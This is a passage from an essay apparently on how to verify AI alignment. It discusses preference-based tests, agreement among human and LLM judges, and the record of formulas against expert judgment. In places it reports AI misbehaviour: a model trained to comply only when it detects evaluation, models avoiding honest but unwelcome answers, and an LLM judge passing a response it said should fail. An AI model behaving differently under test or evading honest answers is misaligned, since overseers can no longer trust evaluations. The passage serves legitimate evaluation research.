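How good 72% accuracy is depends on how many of the agents were aligned. If half were aligned, tossing a coin would score 50%. If 70% were misaligned, failing every agent would score 70% without asking any questions. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish misaligned agents that passed from aligned agents that failed, which is the most important distinction for a safety test.

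The drop from 100% is easier to interpret. A simulated human has fixed weights on exactly the features in the model, and the experimenter can check a verdict against them. A real driver may care about something the model omits or change her mind between questions, and nobody can look up her true reward. The simulation therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, and only the pilot tests those assumptions on a person.

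Later work from Brown's group, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), instead had a robot judge whether it had seen enough demonstrations. The robot can stop when it is confident of doing nearly as well as possible under the demonstrator's unobserved reward, or when it is confident of beating a known safe policy by a set margin. The second standard is more modest, and in practice an overseer may often settle for it.

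### Scoring partial agreement

An agent either passes or fails Brown and colleagues' test. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a graded score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function with a person's ranking of trajectories and needs no true reward to check against. If the reward function orders P pairs as the person does and Q pairs the other way, and there are no ties, the score is

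(P − Q) / (P + Q)

It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example is a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A way of driving that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather park. The two rankings match on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

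The function scores 0.67, and the one pair it gets wrong is the one where it chooses a 10% chance of a crash. Adding pairs on which everybody agrees would raise the score towards 1 without making the car any safer. The score can help developers improve a reward function, but as a safety test it can hide the disagreement an overseer is looking for.

The score does seem to help people design reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time when they saw the score and 65% of the time when they saw only the functions. The "expert" ranking behind the score came from the task's own performance measure, so no human values were involved. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), based the score on the judgments of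 one of its authors, who compared 148 pairs of video clips of a lunar lander. Another 11 practitioners then tuned the lander's eight reward weights by hand. Agents trained with those weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20% if not. With five or six people in each group, the size of that difference is very uncertain.

### Two queries for infinitely many environments

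Brown and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, two queries are enough to verify a rational agent across an infinite set of environments.

For example, suppose the tester's reward function gives the best state 1, the worst state 0 and some other state, say a quiet field, 0.4. She builds an environment where an agent in the field can either stay there forever or take a gamble, with a 39% chance of the best state forever and otherwise the worst. An aligned agent stays, because 0.4 is more than 0.39. In a second environment, she raises the chance to 41%, and an aligned agent gambles. An agent that makes both choices must value the field at between 0.39 and 0.41 on the same scale. Each environment can offer a gamble like this in every state, with the odds set separately for each, so two environments are enough to check the agent's whole reward function to this precision.

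A "query" is a whole environment and its answer is a whole policy, so two queries in a world with 1,000 states involve about 2,000 choices. The tester also has to be able to build any environment, including ones with eternal gambles, and to know that the field is worth 0.4 before she can set the odds. The reviewer can't supply that number. If she could supply one for every state, she would have stated her reward function and wouldn't need a test built from choices.

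She might try to find the number by answering questions about the gambles herself. If she would rather stay in the field than take a 50% gamble, the tester offers 75%, and keeps halving the range with each answer. Six answers narrow it to less than two percentage points. But she would have to choose consistently between gambles that differ very little, and people's choices are often unstable even when the differences are larger. The theorem shows that a test can be very short once the standard is known, so the reviewer's difficulty is learning the standard.

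### Why watching actions is weaker

Most tests of deployed systems check what the agent does instead of asking it preference questions. Brown and colleagues also studied tests of this kind, including some that focus on states where a mistake would be serious. These tests are a sensible way to look for faults, but they can't rule out misalignment.

If a test leaves out even one state, an agent could pass by taking the human's preferred action in every tested state and still take a terrible action in the untested one. That agent isn't aligned, because the definition of alignment covers every state. The tester could rule it out only by checking every state, including, for a chatbot, every conversation anyone might have with it. Random sampling can show that failures are probably rare, but not that there are none.

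Preference questions avoid this problem only if we assume that the agent follows one set of weights everywhere, because then an answer about one route constrains its behaviour on all the others. Under the same assumption, a tester could also learn something about the weights from each action, but usually less than from a preference question, which presents two complete trajectories. An agent that steps left at a fork might be heading for the goal or for the water beyond it, and a single step doesn't show which.

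Verification is harder still if the agent can recognise a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that a test identifies an aligned agent only if no other kind of agent would produce the same results. No finite test of behaviour meets that condition if agents can react to signs that they are being tested, because an agent that always complies and one that complies only under test would produce identical records. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when signs of evaluation were explicit and to behave differently when they were only implicit. This shows that such an agent can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro still thinks behavioural tests are useful for finding failures and for setting bounds on behaviour under the conditions tested, but argues that establishing more than this requires evidence from inside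 the model.

### Does the agent have a ranking to test?

The method needs an agent whose choices fit one consistent ranking. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which tests language models with pairwise choices, gives two conditions for this. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equal, and its preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If both conditions hold, a tester can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If the agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no such numbers exist, and its answers to two questions poorly predict its answer to a third.

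The evidence on language models is mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of short stories about violations of different moral principles, asking which violation was worse. The test used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. A single ranking of the principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets. Only eight sets both fitted a ranking and had at least 90% of the probability on the favoured answer in every pair. Reversing the order of the stories changed the pattern of choices in 26 of 30 comparisons.

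Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices across all the sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of them, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets, so a tester who averaged before checking would have verified a ranking that the model did not follow in any set.

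These results come from the probabilities of the first word of each answer, before any reasoning, and models that reason first might do better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The researchers had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Several models also had a large bias towards options in a particular position, which the researchers removed statistically. A tester can guard against that bias by asking every question with the options in both orders and treating a changed answer as a failure to answer.

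So the assumption of a consistent ranking is probably becoming more realistic. This makes a preference test more informative, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to pass. Wang and colleagues also found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. A test should catch a consistent fault like this, but a rubric that scored only the answers would miss the questions the model had avoided.

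### Do the answers predict what the agent does?

Brown and colleagues assume that the agent's answers reflect the reward it acts on. A short test depends heavily on this assumption. If the six questions that made up the perfect driving test became public, an agent that had seen the answers could pass whatever reward it acted on.

Answers can also fail to predict conduct when nobody is cheating. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94.4% accuracy. The models then did writing tasks in a supposed competition, where a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the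 entries written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could write better. When the prompt simply urged them to do well, judges preferred the result 77% of the time. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so they had not completely ignored the sponsor's promise.

This is a real gap, but effort is only one way a preference could show. A translator may sincerely prefer one charity to another and give it her own money, yet translate no better when her work benefits it. For verification, the closer test is whether an agent that says it prefers a safe route takes that route when it is in control. Wang and colleagues' design comes nearer to this, because choosing a task commits the model to doing it. But the model still knows it is being asked to choose, whereas an agent in use makes most of its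 choices without anyone presenting it with two options.

### Features in common

Adding questions may not help if the human and agent don't share features. Suppose the reviewer cares whether the assistant steers people, but the test describes conversations only by accuracy, length and politeness. No set of weights on those three features can express what she wants. The inference will still find the best-fitting weights, perhaps putting weight on politeness if the steering conversations happened to be polite, and an agent that matched those weights would pass. Muslimani and colleagues' lander study assumes that its eight features are enough, which is reasonable for a lander with a known scoring rule.

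Language models can follow the wrong feature when two features that always appeared together in the questions are later separated. In *Do LLMs learn our preferences or just our behaviors*, Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models examples of a user's choices in which a moral value always came with a writing style, such as kindness with formality. They then reversed the pairing and tested whether the models followed the value or the style. Across nine models, the choices matched the value only 30% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. The models could pick the option with the right value when told which value it was, so they had the concept but had taken the style to be what the user wanted.

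Before the reversal, a model that had learned kindness and a model that had learned formality would have given the same answers, so both would have passed a preference test made of pairs in which the kinder reply was also the more formal one. In weight space, every question in such a test constrains the weights along the same direction and leaves the direction that distinguishes kindness from formality unconstrained. The test can be fixed by adding pairs that separate the two features, such as a kind but casual reply against an unkind but formal one. However, to write those pairs, somebody must already suspect that style and kindness are mixed up, which is hard for a person who can't say what she is reacting to.

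### When the human's choices are noisy or biased

Random mistakes are the easiest problem to handle. In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues prove that an idealised form of their method learns the same best reward function from noisy choices as from clean ones, provided that the person is wrong less than half the time on every pair, even if some pairs are much harder than others. The proof also assumes that some reward function in the model fits all the correct choices, so it doesn't cover missing features. It doesn't cover systematic error either. If a slightly oily tone makes the reviewer choose wrongly on most pairs where it appears, the majority answer on those pairs is wrong, and collecting more choices only strengthens the evidence for it.

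Inferring weights from choices also requires a model of how people choose, and no such model is quite right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the related problem of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, but this need not matter if they would all lead an agent to act the same way. A wrong assumption about how values lead to behaviour is more serious. A person who takes the motorway every day might like motorways, or might hate them and be bad at planning routes. Learning her values and her mistakes together from the same record doesn't solve this. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, which show that even if a learner favours simple explanations, degenerate ones will always be available to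 it.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that very mild errors in a model of human choice can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. These results concern behaviour, so the danger may be smaller for a test like Brown and colleagues', which uses answers to preference questions, where the person at least sees both options. The danger applies more directly to *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers a probability distribution over a language model's objectives from its behaviour and then audits that distribution. This method does not need an agent that can display its reward function, but it depends on assumptions about how the agent turns objectives into behaviour.

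An overseer can catch some of these errors by holding back a fifth of the reviewer's choices and checking whether the inferred weights predict them. The test isn't ready for any agent if the predictions fail. Accurate predictions show that the weights work for conversations like those she has already compared, but the check won't detect a bias that runs through all her comparisons.

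## How far judges agree, and what agreement proves

A company worried about one reviewer's biases can give the same conversations to a second reviewer and see whether the two agree. This is much easier than checking whether either is right, because it doesn't require knowing which conversations were bad. But agreement can look high when reviewers have little in common, and even real agreement may only mean that they make the same mistakes.

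### When almost everything passes

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts and look for misconduct, which is rare. Their verdicts come out like this:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 25 |
| First reviewer clears | 25 | 945 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which judges give the same verdict. Here it is 95%, but two people who each flagged 30 transcripts at random would agree about 94% of the time, because they would both clear nearly all of the transcripts.

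Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the reviewers flagged transcripts at random, each at their actual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Each reviewer flagged 3% of the transcripts, so pₑ is 0.03² + 0.97², or 0.9418, and kappa is about 0.14. If each had flagged half the transcripts and they had still agreed on 95%, kappa would be 0.90.

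Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that kappa can be close to 0 even when judges agree on 85% of cases, especially if the cases are similar. For rare events, they favour also looking at positive agreement, which is the number of shared flags divided by the average number of flags per judge. In the example, positive agreement is 5/30, so when one reviewer flags a transcript, there is a one in six chance that the other flagged it too.

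We can't tell from these figures who is wrong. If only the five transcripts that both reviewers flagged are bad, each reviewer has caught every bad one and wrongly flagged 25 good ones. But if 180 transcripts are bad, and each reviewer independently notices one in six of them, the expected table is the same, even though the two reviewers together have missed 125 bad transcripts.

Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa and works with any number of judges and with missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. For the two reviewers, it also comes to 0.14.

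With more than two judges, comparing each pair can show whether one judge accounts for much of the disagreement. Vanbelle and colleagues use a made-up example in which five obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart-rate traces into normal and abnormal. One calls 12 of them abnormal, while the others each call between six and nine abnormal. Leaving that obstetrician out raises average agreement between pairs from 73% to 88%, and kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. But a reviewer who flags twice as many conversations as her colleagues may be the only one who sees the problem, so a manager who leaves her out to raise agreement may miss it.

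For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the response, the generosity of the judge and whatever is left over. The most common form for a single judge, called ICC(2,1), is

variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between judges + leftover variance)

An ICC of 0.30 means that 30% of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the responses. Another form of the ICC leaves out the variance between judges. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains why the two forms differ: two people can rank faces in the same order of attractiveness even if one scores every face higher. This difference in scoring hardly matters for picking the best faces, but it matters a lot when there is a pass mark, as there usually is in a safety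 test.

### How much a panel can buy

Low reliability limits validity. If a judge's ratings are mostly noise, they can't track the truth closely, however good the judge's underlying standard is. The attenuation formula of the psychologist Charles Spearman, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* sets out, makes this exact:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

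If X is the judge's ratings and Y is a perfect record of what they are meant to measure, the observed correlation between X and Y is the judge's validity. It can be at most the square root of the judge's reliability, because neither the true correlation nor the reliability of Y can exceed 1. A reliability of 0.30 caps validity at about 0.55, and one of 0.09 caps it at 0.30. Kappa behaves roughly like an ICC for yes-or-no verdicts, so the cap for the two reviewers above would be near 0.4. Validity can be lower than the cap, and can be zero even when judgments are perfectly reliable.

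Averaging several judges raises reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n judges when a single judge has reliability ρ:

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about 10 judges if ρ is 0.30 and about 41 if ρ is 0.09. Adding many more judges would help little, because a reliability of 0.80 already allows a validity of up to 0.89.

This works only if the judges' errors are independent. If their errors correlate at 0.2, averaging 41 judges reduces error no more than averaging five independent ones, and hiring a thousand makes almost no difference. Shared errors also raise measured agreement. Judges who all dislike the same harmless turn of phrase will seem more reliable because of it, and the formula will predict good results from fewer of them.

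### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues' study of psychiatrists shows how little experts can agree about an AI system's conduct. The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of imaginary users with mental health problems and collected 360 replies from four models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a rubric and discussing where their marks differed. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight items, without knowing which model wrote it.

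Across the eight items, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the reply set out what an AI can't do) to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The two items about harm were also low, at 0.161 for its likelihood and 0.186 for its severity. These are ICC(2,1) values, which measure the reliability of a single judge, so the Spearman–Brown formula can be used to estimate the reliability of an average over several judges. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings gives between 0.223 and 0.556, and reaching 0.80 would take about 10 psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries.

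Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was worst where the stakes were highest. On their measure of spread, ratings differed by 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies to people with ADHD. Ratings differed slightly more for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations than for the suicide replies. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. More importantly, agreement was poor on every item.

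In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that couldn't. Expert B cared whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made them close the chat. Expert C put cultural context first and was the strictest overall.

On the boundaries item, for example, Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because C reserved high marks for replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C's average mark was 1.69 points below A's.

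C could state this part of the standard in a sentence once someone asked. The two psychiatrists would probably have agreed about whether a reply contained a reminder, since anyone can check that by reading it. They disagreed about whether it needed one, and more practice with the rubric wouldn't have changed that unless one of them had given way.

Some of the other evidence that the psychiatrists have incompatible outlooks is weaker than it looks. When Expert A gave a reply 4 for boundaries, C gave it 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave 2 to 92% of all replies. The negative alpha for the item (−0.203) could reflect a constant difference in strictness rather than opposing judgments. If one judge always gives 2 and another always gives 4, alpha is close to −1. Jafari and colleagues also argue that C consistently saw the replies as both more harmful and less helpful. This assumes that a higher mark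 for harm means more harm, but they describe 5 as the best mark on every item.

The interviews have the usual weakness of explanations given after the fact. Nobody rated a reply twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was inconsistency. For boundaries, though, the explanation fits the ratings so closely that inconsistency can't be the main cause. Three psychiatrists don't represent a profession, and Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can happen but leave open how often it does. Developers could check how common it is in their own data, but a review that Jafari and colleagues cite found that most major RLHF papers don't report agreement between annotators in their methods sections.

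### Experts who agree better

Clinicians can agree about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations in which users, many of them at risk of suicide, talked to chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. All three gave the same rating about three-quarters of the time.

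They used VERA-MH, a rubric that breaks the five aspects into 30 narrow items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear and direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. Clinicians agreed much less when using an earlier version, matching each other only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). These are raw match rates, so they aren't comparable with 0.77, but they are low. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits the improvement partly to narrower questions and to a flow structure that leads the judge from one question to the next.

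The rubric also settles in advance some of the questions that divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. For example, a chatbot scores lower if it fails to remind the user that it is an AI. A clinician who thinks such reminders are pointless can still mark one as missing. The alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that clinicians can apply the rule consistently, but not that they agree with it. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and received training and regular feedback, so outsiders might agree less. When two raters disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

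Agreement is similarly good when judges can check each item against a written source. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tied every rubric item that makes a medical claim to a passage of published evidence. Three physicians who hadn't helped write the items then judged whether one model's answers met them. Average kappa was 0.81 between each physician and a reference built from the other two physicians' judgments, with a fourth physician settling disagreements between those two. Kappa fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 for items about applying evidence to the particular patient, which requires more judgment.

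HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, is in between. Physicians wrote its rubric items, and verdicts record whether physicians thought an answer met them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were passes, chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. By that rough calculation, kappa is a little under 0.4.

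Differences in general strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, so there is little sign of an Expert C. Missing information seems to matter more. Physicians split on 28% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. They also split on 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, so doctors can often agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question. Lacking context, Expert B, one of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, had to imagine who would receive each reply, and said that "I might imagine a different person than you do".

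Filling such gaps is easy but won't improve agreement much, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case. But their model doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, so that figure includes both real differences in quality and disagreement about quality.

Outside medicine, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabelled work by AI models and human experts. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. This figure isn't corrected for chance. If ties were rare and each side won half the time, it would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. Agreement was highest for the weaker models,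 whose work was easier to tell from a person's, which suggests that judges will agree less as models improve. The tasks were also fairly favourable to agreement, since GDPval leaves out work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge.

The studies differ in too many ways to rank them by how far their judges agreed. But the two highest agreement figures come from judges who answered narrow questions chosen by someone else, and agreement was clearly lower when judges had more to decide for themselves. A reviewer working from unwritten values has to decide nearly everything herself.

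### What averaging does to a conflict of values

Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 came from different rules, so averaging them produces a 3 that neither expert would give. A 3 would be a sensible estimate if the two scores were imprecise measurements of the same thing. Hiring 42 psychiatrists, the number the Spearman–Brown formula gives for boundaries, wouldn't fix this. Another 42 might produce nearly the same average, but it would mostly measure how common each view is among psychiatrists. Averaging gives a system a compromise standard that nobody decided on, which is why Jafari and colleagues call it a policy choice.

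An overseer can tell noise from a conflict of values by showing judges some of the same cases again. If judge A gives 4 and judge C gives 2 both times, they have different standards. If each varies between 2 and 4, averaging their scores will help. HealthBench's physicians never judged the same case twice, so their disagreements can't be separated this way. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists looked again at samples with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Judges who are this inconsistent will disagree with each other even if they share the same values.

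Where judges really conflict, one option is to model them separately. Jafari and colleagues point to methods such as jury learning, in which a model predicts each judge's vote and the developer chooses who sits on the jury. They also suggest that experts declare their clinical outlook before rating, so that each rating can be labelled with it. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to judges whose outlook suits a crisis. This makes the choice of standard visible, but somebody still has to make it, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious. The declarations also depend on judges being able to describe their own outlook, which people often do poorly.

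Overseers can also keep the disagreement as data. If two psychiatrists disagree sharply about a reply, the company can have someone look at it more closely or make the system more cautious in such cases. But these cases are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would split physicians, using features such as the length and wording of the rubric item and answer, and did only slightly better than chance. A model working from the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. For now, finding out whether a case is contested means paying at least two people to judge it. Two is barely enough, because a one-to-one split doesn't show whether half the profession agrees with the dissenter or almost nobody does.

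The remaining option is to settle the standard by deliberation. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical, since their psychiatrists had already discussed the rubric and more discussion might only have produced conformity. They also doubt that there is a correct answer to uncover. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is a good objection to treating the outcome as a discovery, but a weaker one to choosing a standard, because a company has to decide whether its assistant will include a reminder. The developers of VERA-MH more or less made this kind of choice when they consulted clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, and then wrote down what chatbots should do.

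Deliberation seems best for questions like the reminder, where people can state the disputed rule and the overseer has the authority to choose. It is less useful when nobody can say what the dispute is about. In those cases, keeping each judge's verdicts separate at least preserves the evidence someone would need to work it out.

### Consensus among LLM judges

Developers increasingly use LLM judges, language models that score other models' work, and these can agree very well with people. The four that Bentley and colleagues tested reached alphas of 0.77 to 0.82 with the clinicians' majority verdicts, about as high as the clinicians' agreement with one another. Yet they missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians had put at "High Potential for Harm". The alpha doesn't show this miss rate, which is more important for a safety test.

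LLM judges can also come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clarifying the clauses on which LLM judges disagree improves a rubric. Their panel had five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into short clauses and rewrote the most contested ones, using the judges' explanations of their verdicts but no human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, picked at random.

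On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, the rewriting raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the random clauses made almost no difference. But the judges' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change. Measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, it moved by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. Han and Kim didn't test whether the two versions were equivalent, so a small gain or loss remains possible.

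The likely reason is that an unclear clause has more than one reading, and the editor cannot know which one the human experts had in mind. It picks one reading, and all five judges follow it. On all three datasets in the study, rewriting the random clauses gave slightly higher agreement with people than rewriting the contested ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

On the other two datasets, HealthBench and a set of everyday dialogues, the method had no effect that met the standard Han and Kim set beforehand. This is only weak evidence that the method fails there. On HealthBench, for example, the rewritten items covered only 15% of the cases. The SummEval result shows that higher consensus doesn't guarantee better alignment with people, but it doesn't show how often one improves without the other.

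In one case from a preliminary check, two judges made the same mistake. One HealthBench item requires that a response ask the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted only of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly explained that the response should fail, but then passed it.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among LLM judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human ratings, or the instructions given to the raters, to decide what those clauses should mean. This takes little work and is probably sensible for news summaries. For the boundaries item in the psychiatrists' rubric, the human ratings would reflect the view of whichever psychiatrist supplied them.

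## Why formulas usually beat expert impressions, and whether that carries over to alignment

Researchers rely on agreement between judges when they can't check whether the judges are right. In some professions, they can check. For example, a parole board predicts whether a prisoner will keep the rules after release, and a few years later the records show whether he did. For about a century, psychologists and sociologists have used such later facts, called outcome measures, to compare experts' overall impressions with simple formulas. The formulas have usually done as well or better. If the same were true for AI agents, the company would have a good reason to calculate overall verdicts instead of asking its reviewer for them.

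### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula is right more often when both receive the same information about a person and choose between a few possible outcomes, such as passing or failing a course. The expert combines the information in her head, while the formula combines it mechanically, following a fixed procedure that a clerk could carry out.

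Meehl was asking how to combine information, whatever its source. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula like any other fact. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that this question was narrow. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended problems and expected formulas to help only with multiple-choice ones. Deciding whether a conversation passes or fails is a multiple-choice problem, but working out what was wrong with it is open-ended.

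### Burgess's parole table

The earliest comparison Meehl found was from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and recorded 21 facts about each, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job. A man scored 1 for each fact that put him in a group with a below-average rate of parole violation and 0 for each of the others, and Burgess added up the points. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the results for 1,000 of the men, which come out like this when some of the groups are merged:

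| Points | Men | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 13–15 | 231 | 4.8% |
| 10–12 | 304 | 23.4% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 2–6 | 110 | 69.1% |

Two prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. The first was right 85% of the time when he predicted success and 30% when he predicted failure. For the second, the figures were 80% and 51%. For predictions from the points, Recht gives 86% for predicted successes and 51% for predicted failures, while Meehl's own figures, in the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, are 76% and 69%. Both sets of figures are correct. Recht's follow if everyone with at least ten points counts as a predicted success, and Meehl's follow if seven points are enough.

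With the line at ten, the points matched or beat both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. They also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists left an unknown number as doubtful. But 71.5% of the men kept their parole, so predicting success for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Predictions from the points were right for 72.2% of the men with the line at ten and 75.7% with the line at seven. Burgess had also tested the points on the same men whose records he used to set them, although Meehl thought the sample was large enough for this to matter little.

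Moving the cutoff changes the kind of mistake much more than the number. A cutoff of ten points flags 71% of the violators and clears 73% of the others. A cutoff of seven flags only 27% of the violators but clears 95% of the others. The formula can't determine which cutoff is better, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Later parole tables predicted outcomes no better. Schuessler reports that 22 of them made, on average, 16% fewer errors than predicting the usual outcome for everyone. Knowing the prisoners personally didn't help either. In 1934 a researcher asked prisoners for their hunches about how 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. By 1950 the outcomes of 110 were known, and the hunches had been slightly less accurate than Burgess's method.

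### What the large reviews found

The largest review covers 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting health or human behaviour, including diagnoses, success in training and business failures. William Grove and colleagues published it in full in 2000, after Grove and Meehl had given the main results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). For each study, the reviewers took the median difference between the two methods and counted one as better only if it led by a clear margin, roughly 60% correct against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in eight, and the other 64 were about even.

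That count comes from the 1996 summary. Recht gives nearly the same shares for the 2000 version, with formulas doing better in 46% of studies, experts doing better in under 6%, and the two about even in 48%. Palo Alto University summarizes the same studies differently, reporting that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and much better in about a third of comparisons.

The eight wins for experts had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify a field where experts reliably do better. The experts' experience and training made little difference. In most of the studies, the experts also had more information than the formula. A 1943 study of Minnesota students is typical. A clerk put two numbers, an aptitude score and a school record, into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For men, the equation's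 predictions correlated at 0.45 with first-term grades and the counsellors' at 0.35. For women, the two were practically equal, at 0.70 and 0.69.

Interviews may even make expert judgments worse. Grove and colleagues reported in 2000 that experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview. One possible reason is that experts give too much weight to a vivid half-hour with a person and too little to a dull but more predictive file. An overseer who chats with an agent before judging its record could make the same mistake, though none of these studies tested that.

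Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, formulas were 13% more accurate than practitioners. They did better in 52% of the comparisons, about as well in 38% and worse in 10%.

In hiring and university admissions, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies. They compared how well each method's predictions correlated with what happened:

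| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
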